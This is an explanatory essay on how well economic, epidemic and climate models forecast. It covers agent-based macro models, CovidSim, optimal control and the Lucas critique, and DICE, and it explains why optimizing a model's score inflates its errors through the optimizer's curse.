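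They also warned against a popular benchmark, a large VAR with seven variables. Even with two quarters of past data for each variable, such a model has 105 parameters to estimate. Forecasters use statistical techniques to constrain the estimates, but a VAR with three variables still tended to do better, so beating only the large VAR is weak evidence that a new model forecasts well.

Calm periods make the comparison less informative. Gürkaynak and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Rochelle Edge and Gürkaynak that a DSGE model forecast about as well as predicting the average. The US economy was so stable in those years that there was little for any model to predict. Much of the Austrian test covers a similarly calm period, so it could hardly show whether the ABM can foresee a crisis.

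Gürkaynak and colleagues count a test as out-of-sample only if it covers the period after economists finished building the model. Economists choose a model's form partly to fit the history they know, and estimating its parameters on older data alone doesn't change that. In several cases, the DSGE model's forecasts got worse relative to its rivals' towards the end of the period, after its designers had published it. By this stricter standard, the lockdown forecast is out-of-sample, but the 2010–2019 results for Austria are not.

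### Tests in other countries

Di Domenico and colleagues first repeated the Austrian tests and got similar results. The model did worse in Italy, where the economy was less stable. Its errors in forecasting GDP one quarter ahead were 33% to 39% larger than an autoregression's, depending on the number of agents. Its errors three years ahead were 14% to 18% smaller, though that advantage could be due to chance.

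The model did not predict Italy's debt crisis of 2011–2013. Its forecasts also tended to return to the same average whether it started in an expansion or a recession. Di Domenico and colleagues think one cause may be that the simulated firms and households form expectations from data going back to 1996, so recent events hardly change those expectations.

They also varied the number of agents, starting with one for every 100,000 real people or firms. For Austria, they went up to one for each. Accuracy barely changed. They explain that everyone in the model shares the same expectations, and that firms in an industry all use the same production method, so extra agents add little variety. In their view, the data on individual people, firms and industries contribute only marginally to the forecasts.

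This result weakens the argument that more detailed models are more trustworthy, at least when the added detail is more copies of similar agents. It does not rule out gains from agents who behave differently from one another.

Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, tried to achieve such gains. Their team included Doyne Farmer, who has called for more tests of this kind. They added a housing market, more realistic lending and households with different incomes and wealth. They used neural networks to calibrate the seven parameters that mattered most, five for firms' production targets and two for firms' prices.

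In forecasts for 38 countries from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017, the new model did better overall than both an autoregression and the original Austrian agent-based model. Its errors were lower than the Austrian model's in 33 of the 38 countries. The real data were also more probable under the new model than under the Austrian one in about 65% of cases.

This is the strongest evidence so far that improving an ABM can improve its forecasts. Wiese and colleagues changed the rules, the households and the calibration together, so it is less clear which change improved the forecasts. The starting dates also left out the financial crisis and the pandemic.

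Wiese and colleagues measured how far a typical single run was from the data, while Poledna and colleagues, in the Austrian study, first averaged 500 runs. If half the runs predict growth of 1%, the other half predict 3% and actual growth is 2%, the average is exactly right but every run is wrong by a percentage point. The size of the improvement therefore can't be compared directly with the Austrian results.

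### The euro area and the 2008 crisis

Hommes and Poledna extended the Austrian model to the euro area and added a limit on firms' borrowing based on the value of their assets. When asset prices fall, firms can borrow less and cut investment, which pushes prices down further. This table shows how much smaller three models' errors were than an autoregression's in GDP forecasts covering 2005 to 2019.

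| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM without credit limits | 0.3% | 25.4% | 61.3% |
| ABM with credit limits | 5.4% | 30.4% | 70.3% |
| DSGE | 9.5% | 34.0% | 69.4% |

Hommes and Poledna conclude that their ABM outperforms the DSGE model, which is true for interest rates and household consumption at most horizons, but the two are about equal for GDP. The ABM's large gains over the autoregression are also partly due to the autoregression's poor performance in these years. Its three-year error was 12.4%, compared with 7.7% for a VAR, whereas in Austria it had easily beaten the VAR.

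Hommes and Poledna also tested the model on the financial crisis, giving it data only up to the end of 2006 and running it forward three years. With credit limits, it produced a recession without any outside shock, though a milder one than occurred. When they also gave it the actual collapse in exports, its GDP forecasts came very close to the data. Without credit limits, it did not predict a recession, and neither did the DSGE model.

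Hommes and Poledna published this result in 2023. After the 2008 crisis, many economists had urged modellers to include financial mechanisms such as credit limits, so knowledge of the crisis helped determine the model's form. The result shows that credit limits can explain the recession, but not that an economist in 2006 would have thought to include them, or that the model would predict a crisis with a different cause.

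A model with small average errors can also miss a recession. For forecasts starting in 2007 and 2008, the DSGE model's errors in predicting GDP three years ahead were 50% smaller than the autoregression's, and those of the ABM with credit limits were 54% smaller. But when the DSGE model and the ABM started from data up to 2006, only the ABM predicted a recession.

Although this evidence is incomplete, the Bank of Canada has already adopted a version of the Austrian model alongside its existing models. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025), which presents free software for running the model, describes growing use of ABMs by policy institutions. Researchers are also testing how little data such models need. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes an ABM built from input-output tables. If its forecasts are competitive, these tables contain more information about the whole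 economy than standard methods extract.

### CovidSim and the policies nobody followed

CovidSim, the best-known ABM of an epidemic, simulates people who live in households, attend schools or workplaces, and infect one another. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London used it to predict about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus. They predicted that a package of milder measures, such as isolating the sick and shielding people over 70, might halve that number. They recommended much stricter measures, and the UK government ordered a lockdown a week later.

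Nobody can test the prediction of 510,000 deaths directly, because Britain did not follow the policy it assumed. The scenario also assumed that people would behave as normal while the epidemic spread, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely. The UK later recorded more than 200,000 deaths involving COVID-19 despite lockdowns and vaccines. That makes a very high toll without those measures more believable, but it does not show whether the toll would have been 300,000 or 600,000.

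The prediction did not depend much on the model's detail. In a textbook epidemic where everyone mixes at random, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where R is the number of people that each infected person infects at the start. The Imperial team's central value for R was 2.4, which gives a z of about 88%. They also assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die. In a population of 65 million, that comes to about 515,000 deaths. CovidSim's households and schools were needed to compare policies such as school closures, and those comparisons are much harder to check.

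Critics called the program's code unreliable. Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran it in 2020 and reproduced the report's main results. This showed that the published numbers came from the model, but not that the model was right about the epidemic.

In an October 2020 *BMJ* study, Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh also reproduced the results. They found that CovidSim would have forecast the first wave of deaths well with R set to about 3.5, above the range of 2.0 to 2.6 considered in the original report. They already knew the death figures, so this was a fit to known data.

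The finding about schools matters more for choosing policies. In the model, adding school and university closures to a package of milder measures reduced peak demand for intensive care but increased total deaths. The closures left more people without immunity, so a larger second wave followed when restrictions ended. The model did not include vaccination. Delaying infections could save lives once a vaccine was on the way, so the closures might rank as better or worse depending on whether one was coming.

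In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues published a study of how uncertainty in CovidSim's 940 parameters affected its predictions. They found that 19 of the parameters had the most influence, and that the model magnified uncertainty about these by up to 300%. Even after they allowed for this uncertainty, the model's predictions did not convincingly match the recorded deaths. They concluded that the model's structure and the assumed scenarios also needed to be examined.

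Defenders of CovidSim reply that the government did not need a precise forecast. The model predicted that, under the milder measures, demand for hospital beds would be at least eight times capacity. Even if that prediction was three times too high, hospitals would still have been overwhelmed. This is a good defence of the main warning, because the predicted gap between the policies was larger than the likely error. The defence is much weaker for choices between similar packages, such as whether to close schools as well, because a modest error could reverse their ranking.

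### Why accurate GDP forecasts are not enough

A GDP forecast can reveal little about policy, as the two euro-area ABMs show. One year ahead, the typical error was about 2.5% for the model without credit limits and 2.3% for the model with them, but the difference between the models is very large for a government deciding how strictly to regulate bank lending.

Di Domenico and colleagues found that lending has little effect on total output in the original Austrian model, because a firm that is refused a loan can overdraw its bank account and keep producing. When they ran the model for 50 years, the banking system's capital became negative but the economy kept growing. Someone searching for the best lending rule in such a model would find that tight and loose rules lead to almost the same GDP. If the model had credit limits, they could find that cutting off lending in a downturn causes a recession.

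A better check would follow the tariff test that Adão and colleagues proposed. An ABM predicts losses for each industry, so researchers could compare industries that a lockdown closed with similar ones that it left open. This would test the predicted effect of the policy, but it would be difficult because governments closed the industries with the most personal contact, and customers were avoiding many of these anyway.

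GDP forecasts, however accurate, cannot show whether a model can predict a policy's effects. The autoregression forecast GDP as accurately as the Austrian ABM, even though it has no input for a tax rate, a lending rule or a lockdown.

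## What happened when economists optimized their own models

Economists have sometimes searched a whole model for the policy with the best score. In the 1960s and 1970s they did this with models of unemployment and inflation. Since 1992, William Nordhaus and others have done it with DICE, a climate-economy model. Governments seldom adopted these policies without changes, so the record mostly covers what the searches recommended and how trustworthy those recommendations were.

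### Steering an economy by its score

Optimal control is a method for steering a system towards chosen targets. Economists borrowed some of its techniques from aerospace engineering. Kalchbrenner (1976), in *Interim Staff Report*, explained the method to the Federal Reserve committee that sets US monetary policy. In practice it works like this:

1. Economists estimate a model's equations from past data.
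2. They choose targets, such as low unemployment and low inflation, and decide how much each one matters.
3. A computer searches for the path of the policy instruments, such as the money supply, that comes closest to the targets over several years.
4. Officials carry out only the first quarter of the plan, then repeat the search with new data.

The score is usually a loss, which is a welfare function turned upside down so that lower is better. A simple version is

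L = 2U² + π²

where U is the unemployment rate and π is inflation, both in percent. Squaring makes one large miss worse than several small ones. Unemployment of 6% with inflation of 3% gives a loss of 81, while 5% for both gives 75. Critics called such formulas arbitrary. Kalchbrenner replied that policymakers face the same difficulty whether or not anyone writes the weights down.

In *Optimal Macroeconomic Control Policies* (1976), Craine, Havenner and Tinsley applied the method to the US economy from 1971 to mid-1974. Their model had 21 estimated equations and 40 accounting identities. They used the weights above and added small terms for changes in inflation and interest rates. The table gives the total loss the model predicted for each policy.

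| Policy | Loss |
|---|---|
| What the government actually did | 1,115 |
| Best path for the money supply alone | 972 |
| Best paths for money and government spending, with a small penalty for unusual settings | 943 |
| Best paths for both, with no penalty | 749 |

More than half of the total improvement appeared only after Craine and colleagues removed the penalty. The wage equation contained a peculiar term that made wages grow more slowly when unemployment rose by a large percentage. A rise from 4% to 5% is a 25% increase, but a rise from 0.5% to 5% is a 900% increase. The winning plan exploited this by pushing unemployment almost to zero for one quarter, despite a burst of inflation, and then letting it jump. The plan also required negative government spending in two quarters, which Craine and colleagues interpreted as tax rises.

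They did not recommend this plan and noted that the effect was specific to their model. The penalty had kept the search near conditions for which the model had data. Precise timing was critical when the money supply was the only instrument. When Craine and colleagues kept the average money supply from the second row of the table but made it grow at a constant rate, the loss rose to 1,626, well above the loss from the government's actual policy. The gain from that plan therefore depended on the model having the right delays between a policy and its effects. Timing mattered much less for the plan in the third row, which also used government spending. Replacing that plan with constant spending and steady money growth, with the same averages, raised the loss by only 7.6%, to 1,015.

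Kalchbrenner noted that uncertainty about a policy's effect is usually a reason to use less of it. Suppose officials want to raise output by 10, and each unit of spending raises it by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they spend x, the expected squared miss is

(10 − x)² + 0.25x²

which is smallest at x = 8. This calculation allows for doubt about the size of an effect. It would not have revealed that the wage equation had the wrong form.

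### Britain's Committee on Policy Optimisation

In 1976 the British government asked a committee to judge the feasibility and value of using optimal control at the Treasury, according to *Committee on Policy Optimisation*, an entry in Parliament's official record (Hansard (1978)). R. J. Ball of the London Business School chaired the committee, and the government arranged to publish its report on 18 April 1978.

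Hall, Harnett and Stephenson (1988), in *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models*, list the three main objections that had arisen by the time of the report:

- economists did not know which model of the economy was correct
- they had no agreed objective function, the formula that scores the results
- people would change their behaviour when policy changed.

During questions in the House of Commons in May 1978, the MP Terence Higgins saw no reason why ministers should not state their objectives explicitly and so supply the missing function (Hansard 1978). When the government answered the report in July, it planned to appoint three research economists and said the Treasury would continue to study optimization (Hansard, *Policy Optimisation*), but it did not commit to choosing policies that way.

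Economists used the method more widely over the next ten years. By 1988, Hall and colleagues thought the main remaining objection was uncertainty about how the economy worked. They tested part of this problem on the Bank of England's forecasting model, which had about 600 variables. They searched for a path of government spending that would keep Britain's current account (its balance of trade and income with other countries) at zero from 1988 to 1990.

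The plan came close to the target when economists ran the model without random shocks. When they ran it 500 times with shocks and averaged the results, the typical miss was about 3.6 times as large. A revised plan that allowed for the shocks reduced that miss by 84%. All these runs used the same equations, so the improvement would carry over to the real economy only if the equations were right.

### Lucas's argument

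The objection about behaviour did the most damage to optimal control. The economist Robert Lucas gave its best-known statement in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued as follows:

1. A model's equations summarize decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect to happen, including what they expect the government to do.
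3. When the government changes how it sets policy, people who notice will change their expectations and then their decisions.
4. Equations estimated under the old policy will therefore stop holding under the new one.
5. Comparing policies with the old equations is invalid, however well those equations have forecast.

An invented example shows what this can do to an optimizer. Suppose that unemployment really follows

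U = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

where πᵉ is the inflation that people expect. Unemployment falls below 5% only if inflation turns out higher than expected. For years inflation has varied around 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who ignores expectations and fits a line to these years will find

U = 6 − 0.5π

The line fits perfectly. With the loss function 2U² + π², the best point on it is 4% inflation and 4% unemployment. The predicted loss there is 48, compared with 54 at the old inflation rate of 2%.

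The government adopts the plan, and people come to expect 4% inflation. Unemployment returns to 5%, and the loss is 66. The economist concludes that the relationship has shifted, fits a new line, and optimizes again.

| Round | Expected inflation at the start | Inflation chosen | Loss the model predicts | Loss once people adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 48.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 4.7% | 65.3 | 71.8 |
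| 3 | 4.7% | 4.9% | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Eventually | 5.0% | 5.0% | 75.0 | 75.0 |

In each of the first three rounds, the model predicts an improvement and the result is worse than before.

Lucas's own version starts with sellers who see their prices rise but can't tell whether their product has become more valuable or all prices are rising. The share of an unexpected rise that they treat as a real gain is

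θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²)

where τ² measures how much individual prices vary relative to one another, and σ² measures how unpredictable the general price level is. If the two are equal, sellers treat half of the rise as real and increase production accordingly. If erratic policy triples σ², they treat only a quarter as real, and the same surprise has half the effect on output. A change of policy can therefore alter the slope of the fitted line as well as its position.

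The error can also make a policy look less effective than it is. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit affects business investment, assuming that firms would regard the credit as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end have a reason to buy equipment while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could increase firms' desired capital by about seven times as much as the standard method implied. In a more realistic case, the ratio was about 4.5.

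Lucas accepted that the models of his time forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting their equations to correct for recent errors, which helped them predict the next quarter but not the effects of an untried policy. He also thought that if the government followed a stable rule that people understood, economists could work out how people would respond and so evaluate the policy. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

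### Why a government abandons its best plan

Using the right model of expectations removes the mistake in the example but does not make optimal control safe. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that policymakers can get a worse result by choosing the best action in each period than by committing to a rule, even when they know the effects of their actions and agree on what is good for society.

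Suppose the government in the example promises zero inflation. If people believe it, keeping the promise gives unemployment of 5% and a loss of 50. But once people expect zero inflation, the government can reduce unemployment to 3.3% and the loss to about 33 by raising inflation to 3.3%. People who understand this will instead expect inflation of 5%, the only rate at which the government gains nothing by surprising them. Inflation is then 5%, unemployment is still 5%, and the loss is 75.

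Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Kydland and Prescott also give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences, but people build anyway because they know that once the houses are there, the government's best choice will be to protect them. A law against building there would solve the problem.

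They recommended comparing simple rules, choosing one that works well, and making it hard to change. For example, Congress could require a two-year delay before any new monetary or tax rule takes effect. A system that recalculates the best policy every quarter does the opposite, unless something binds the government to its earlier promises.

Kydland and Prescott also simulated repeated optimization in an artificial economy where firms correctly anticipate how the government sets an investment tax credit. Each round had three steps:

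1. Economists estimate how firms invest.
2. The government uses optimal control to choose a new rule for the credit, assuming that firms will keep investing in the same way.
3. Firms adapt to the new rule, and the economists estimate their behaviour again.

Repeated optimization usually settled on a policy, but a simple rule could always do better, typically by a wide margin. In one case, the economy improved for two rounds and then deteriorated, ending up clearly worse than if the government had left the credit alone. In another, the process never settled, and each new policy produced larger swings in the economy. Because Kydland and Prescott built these economies themselves, the simulations show that repeated optimization can do harm, but not how often it would in practice.

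### How much behaviour really changes

Economists accepted the Lucas critique quickly. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize describes how the critique led to demand for models built on individual decisions and expectations. The DSGE models that central banks now use came out of that work.

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found "virtually no evidence" from data that confirmed the critique, and many studies that contradicted it for particular relationships.

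They illustrated one such test with the demand for money in Britain. The test is to find a time when the process that sets a policy variable clearly changed, then check whether the equation for people's behaviour changed too. If people had based their decisions on expectations formed under the old policy, the behaviour equation should have shifted. Carlo Favero and David Hendry had found in 1992 that the money supply process changed in Britain while the demand for money stayed stable.

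Later tests gave similar results. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer (2003), among others, found that models without explicit expectations often stayed stable through well-documented changes in US monetary policy.

In the inflation example, whether optimizing helps depends on how much expected inflation rises. If the government raises inflation from 2% to 4% and expected inflation rises only to 2.2%, unemployment stays at 4.1% and the loss is 49.6, so the new policy is better than the old one. It becomes worse only once expected inflation passes about 2.7%. If expectations adjust slowly or only partly, optimizing could therefore still produce a useful gain, at least for a few years.

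These tests are less reassuring about an unrestricted search. They cover policy changes that governments made, and some of those may have been too small for people to rethink their habits. An optimizer can choose a much larger change. A test may also fail to detect a real shift, especially when the economy's random shocks change in size at the same time. Ericsson and Irons make a good case against assuming that every equation fails whenever policy changes, but their evidence does not show that an equation will hold under a policy unlike any in the data.

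The high inflation of the 1970s, often cited as the decisive case, has more than one possible explanation. Lucas pointed out that models predicted the start of that inflation but missed how much worse the trade-off with unemployment would become. Craine and colleagues noted that oil and food prices also rose sharply, and those increases could have raised inflation and unemployment together without any change in how people formed expectations.

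### The score that DICE maximizes

In DICE, the computer searches for the path of emission cuts that gives the highest welfare across all generations. In simplified form, the objective is

W = sum over years t of Nₜ · u(cₜ)/(1 + ρ)ᵗ, with u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where Nₜ is the population and cₜ is average consumption. The parameter ρ is the rate at which later generations count for less, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. (If η is 1, u(c) is the logarithm of c.)

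Climate policy affects consumption through the damage from warming, Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T², and through the cost of cutting a share μ of emissions. As a share of output, that cost is

Λ = c(t)μ^θ

Because the exponent θ is 2.6, removing half of all emissions costs only about a sixth as much as removing all of them. The factor c(t) falls over time whatever anyone does, which favours waiting.

*Modeling myths*, by Grubb, Wieners and Yang, describes the optimum in the 2016 version. After an initial drop, emissions rise until 2050 and then fall to zero in 2130. Spending on emission cuts never exceeds 0.8% of GDP. By 2100, climate damage takes 2% of a world economy that has grown sevenfold since 2015. Under these assumptions, future generations are so much richer that the damage is a minor problem for them in the model.

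### What a dollar of future damage is worth today

The discount rate follows from the welfare function and is approximately

r = ρ + ηg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be about 7.4 times richer in a century. With η at 1.45, an extra dollar is then worth only 5.5% as much to them as it would be to people today. If ρ is 1.5%, their welfare also counts for only 22% as much. Multiplying the two gives 1.2%, so one dollar of damage counts as 1.2 cents.

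Nordhaus used these values of ρ and η in the 2016 version. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the UK government used 0.1% and 1. With growth of 2% and continuous compounding, the possible combinations give:

| ρ | η | Discount rate r | Value today of $1 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.4% | 1.2 cents |
| 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | 3.0 cents |
| 0.1% | 1.45 | 3.0% | 5.0 cents |
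| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | 12 cents |

Someone using Stern's values would pay ten times as much as someone using Nordhaus's to prevent the same damage a century from now, even if they agreed about every physical and economic effect. In DICE, the marginal cost of cutting emissions is proportional to μ^1.6, where μ is the fraction of emissions cut. A tenfold rise in the estimated benefit of each ton cut therefore makes the best cut about four times as deep, up to the limit of 100%.

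The dollar's value also depends on economic growth over the century, which nobody knows. If growth were 1% instead of 2%, the dollar would be worth about 5 cents under Nordhaus's values and about 33 cents under Stern's.

### The optimal temperature kept moving

In 2018, the year he won the Nobel Prize, Nordhaus calculated that optimal warming would be about 3.5 °C in 2100. Grubb and colleagues report 3 °C for the 2016 version of his model. Governments had agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2 °C.

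Martin Hänsel and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, updated the same model. They corrected how it represented the carbon cycle and the warming caused by emissions, and used a damage function with losses about three times as large. For ρ and η, they used the values that experts had given in a survey rather than a single pair. The optimal path met the 2 °C target under about three-quarters of the experts' views and the 1.5 °C target under about a third.

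Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) also revised the climate equations, raised the damage estimates, and changed the discounting and the treatment of greenhouse gases other than industrial carbon dioxide. The optimum fell to about 2.7 °C.

| Source | Damage at 3 °C | Values used for discounting | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2018 | About 2% of output | Nordhaus's choice | 3.5 °C |
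| Hänsel and colleagues, 2020 | Almost 7% of output | Survey of experts | 2 °C or less for about three-quarters of views |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024 | 3.1% of output | New rates that decline over time | About 2.7 °C |

Nordhaus's own optimum fell by about 0.8 °C in six years, more than the gap between the two Paris targets. Some of that change is progress, because a better carbon cycle makes the model more accurate regardless of anyone's values. A government that had adopted the old optimum would have good reason to revise it. But the damage estimates remain weakly supported at high temperatures, and a change in ρ can move the optimum even when no one has learned anything about the climate.

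### Costs that depend on earlier action

Most critics of DICE have focused on damage and discounting. Grubb and Wieners (2020), in *Modeling Myths*, an earlier version of the paper with Yang, criticized the cost function. In DICE, removing all emissions in 2050 costs the same whether the world has spent 30 years preparing or has done nothing.

Power stations last for decades, and new technologies need factories, networks and trained workers. Grubb and colleagues estimate that major energy transitions take 20 to 40 years. Early purchases of a new technology also make later ones cheaper, as happened with solar power.

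DICE has no equation that stops the world from replacing its energy system within a few years, and an optimizer can exploit that omission. When Grubb and Wieners ran the model with damage ten times as high, the optimal plan cut emissions to a quarter of their previous level in the first time step and to zero soon afterwards. The normal DICE path looks smooth only because waiting costs little in the model and the planner has perfect foresight.

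Grubb and colleagues changed the cost function to

Λ = c(t)[(1 − p)μ^θ + p · k · v^θ]

where v is the speed at which μ is rising, and k depends on how long a transition normally takes. The first part is the usual cost of keeping emissions low. The second is the cost of changing the system, which people pay only while they are changing it. The parameter p, which they call pliability, sets the balance between the two. If p is 0, this is ordinary DICE.

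Suppose p is 1 and the world must remove all emissions within 30 years. It could do this at a steady pace, or wait 20 years and do it in the last ten. If it waits, it must cut emissions three times as fast for a third of the time. With θ at 2.6, waiting multiplies the total cost by 3^2.6 ÷ 3, or about 5.8, before accounting for discounting or falling costs.

The optimal plan initially spends 0.055% of GDP on emission cuts when p is 0 and about 0.3% when p is 1. With p at 1, warming stays below 2.3 °C even with the low standard damage estimates. If damage is three times as high, initial spending rises to 1% of GDP and warming stays below 2 °C. Grubb and colleagues found that pliability affected the optimal plan about as much as uncertainty over damage did.

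Nobody has measured p. Grubb and colleagues think the evidence points to a value between 0.5 and 1, but they offer this as a claim for others to test. Learning also does not always favour faster action. Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai showed in 2000 that if research lowers costs, a government may do better to wait for the cheaper technology. If experience lowers costs, the effect could be more or less early action, although their numerical example favoured more. The objection that DICE leaves out inertia is stronger, because no plausible energy system can change immediately.

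### Nordhaus's defence

In *A Question of Balance* (2008), Nordhaus presented the optimal path as a benchmark for measuring how efficient or inefficient other policies are. He has never expected a world government to carry it out. If one plan costs twice as much as another for the same reduction in warming, the comparison may be useful even if neither plan is optimal. People can also make that comparison without agreeing on ρ when the two plans have similar timing of costs and benefits.

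Nordhaus defends his discount rate by arguing that savers and investors could put money into capital that earns a market return, so a climate project that returns less would leave future generations poorer than they could have been. He therefore chose ρ and η so that the model's return on capital matches real market returns. Stern's side replies that market returns reflect how living people trade off their own consumption over time, and that future generations have no say in them. Nordhaus's argument is strongest when governments would actually invest the money for future generations if they did not spend it on the climate.

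DICE is also small and free to use, so Hänsel's team and Grubb's team could replace the parts they disputed and report how the answer changed.

Treating the optimum as a benchmark makes an error less dangerous but does not make the number more reliable. US agencies used DICE and two other models to estimate the social cost of carbon. That figure depends on the same discount rate and damage function as the optimal temperature, so those two assumptions could determine whether a regulation passed a cost-benefit test even if no one adopted Nordhaus's path.

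### Different failures need different evidence

The macroeconomic models could go wrong because people changed their behaviour. In the inflation example, the fitted line was accurate until the government acted on it. Economists can look for this failure after a policy change by checking whether the old equations still hold. They can reduce the risk by modelling expectations and choosing rules that people understand. More data on how people respond to new policies would help.

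The optimum in DICE can move by more than a degree even if nobody changes their behaviour. It depends on ρ, which is a judgement about how much future people matter, and on estimates of damage at temperatures no modern economy has experienced. Better climate data can improve only the damage estimates.

Each case has some of the other's problem. The loss weights in macroeconomic models were also value judgements. If the government in the inflation example cared twice as much about inflation as about unemployment, the best point on the first fitted line would have 1.3% inflation instead of 4%. Craine and colleagues suspected that policymakers in the early 1970s had different priorities from their own, because the optimum they calculated had lower unemployment and higher inflation than the actual policy.

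The cost function in DICE resembles the equations that Lucas criticized, because it stays fixed when policy changes even though early action alters later costs. Expectations about policy also affect investment. Kydland and Prescott suspected in 1977 that companies were holding back investment in new oil supplies because they expected price controls. Companies deciding whether to build clean power stations may likewise hold back if they doubt that a government will keep its promise of a high carbon price.

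Learning the welfare function from data would not avoid the dispute over values. Nordhaus inferred ρ and η partly from market returns, while Hänsel and colleagues took them from a survey of experts. Both methods use evidence about what people want, but they lead to very different climate policies, and someone still has to decide whose preferences the data should represent.

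## Why optimization enlarges a model's errors

A model can be accurate for most policies and badly wrong about the one that scores highest. Ordinary tests can miss this because they average a model's errors over many cases. Optimization selects the highest-scoring policy, and a policy is more likely to score highest if the model overrates it. In Craine and colleagues' study, much of the winning plan's score came from the odd term in the wage equation.

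### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a government compares 100 policies, none of which has any effect on welfare. A model scores each one with an independent random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The average score is close to zero, so the model looks unbiased. But the highest of the 100 scores would average about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2, even though the chosen policy would not improve welfare in either case.

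Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). The effect resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

Suppose the true effects of real policies, G, vary with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each policy's score is S = G + e, where e is the error and has a variance of 1. The score's variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.12, and the best of 100 policies scores about 2.5 × 1.12 = 2.8.

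To find how much of that score is real, look for the number b that makes bS the most accurate estimate of G. The average squared error of this estimate is

0.25(1 − b)² + b²

The first term comes from variation in true effects and the second from the model's errors. The sum is smallest when 0.25(1 − b) = b, which gives

b = 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2

The winning policy therefore delivers about 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56, where b = 0.2 is the variance of the true effects divided by the variance of the scores. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. *SAGE* (2026) applies the same formula to a search for better AI prompts, because the apparent gain of 29.4% was likely too high.

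Choosing the policy with the highest score is still sensible here. A random policy produces no gain on average, and searching 1,000 policies instead of 100 raises the real gain from 0.56 to about 0.72. Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the estimate is too high but the decision is not necessarily bad.

Choosing the policy with the highest score can lead to a bad decision when the model is much less certain about some policies than others. In an example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, five options are each worth 10, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Five harmful options are each worth −20, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 100. A harmful option gets the highest score about nine times in ten.

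Shrinkage can prevent this mistake. The ten true values have an average of −5 and a standard deviation of 15, so b is 0.98 for the well-understood options and 0.02 for the uncertain ones. The best score is typically about 12 among the well-understood options and about 96 among the uncertain ones. Shrinkage pulls each score towards −5, which changes these two to about 12 and −3.

The correction works only if economists know roughly how large the errors are. If they put the errors of the harmful options at 10 instead of 100, the 96 shrinks only to about 65 and a harmful option ranks first again. Arbital warns that a wide search will tend to find such mistakes too.

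### A straight line that fits well

Optimization can also go wrong when the data contain no random error at all. Let x be the size of a policy, such as a tax, and suppose its true effect on welfare is

x − x²/2

Welfare peaks at x = 1, and any policy larger than 2 does harm. Governments have only tried values from 0 to 0.4. An economist fits a straight line to those cases by least squares and gets

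0.8x + 0.013

The line explains 99.6% of the variation in the data, and its error is at most about 0.013. The economist then uses the line to choose among policies up to x = 3.

| Policy x | Predicted welfare | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | −1.50 |

The line keeps rising, so the highest-scoring policy is always the largest one allowed. At x = 3, the line predicts a gain of 2.4, but the policy causes a loss of 1.5. More data between x = 0 and x = 0.4 would give almost the same line. The economist could test for a curve, but the curve is slight over that range. If each welfare measurement had a random error of 0.1, the economist would need about 1,100 observations for an even chance of detecting the curve.

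The harm from optimizing the line depends on which policies the search may consider. If x is limited to 0.5, the search picks x = 0.5, and actual welfare is 0.375, close to the 0.41 the line predicted. If the limit is 1, the search picks x = 1, which happens to be the true optimum.

### Gains that did not exist

Newer statistical methods can have this problem even though they can fit curves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tested several of them on refugee resettlement. Two earlier studies had proposed sending refugees to the places where a model predicted they were most likely to find work, with predicted employment gains ranging from 22% to 75%.

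Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar programme in which no assignment could raise total employment. Each person's chance of finding a job was the average of a personal number and a number for the location. Suppose Anna's number is 0.6, Ben's is 0.2, and the two cities' numbers are 0.5 and 0.1. If Anna goes to the better city and Ben to the other, her chance is 55% and his is 15%. If they swap, each has a 35% chance. The expected number of jobs is 0.7 either way.

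The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more across 43 locations. The method from one of the earlier studies produced an estimated gain of about 60%, although the true gain was zero.

The models had passed the usual accuracy checks. Retraining them on resampled data and re-evaluating the assignments removed most of the false gain for one type of model, but much less of it for the others.

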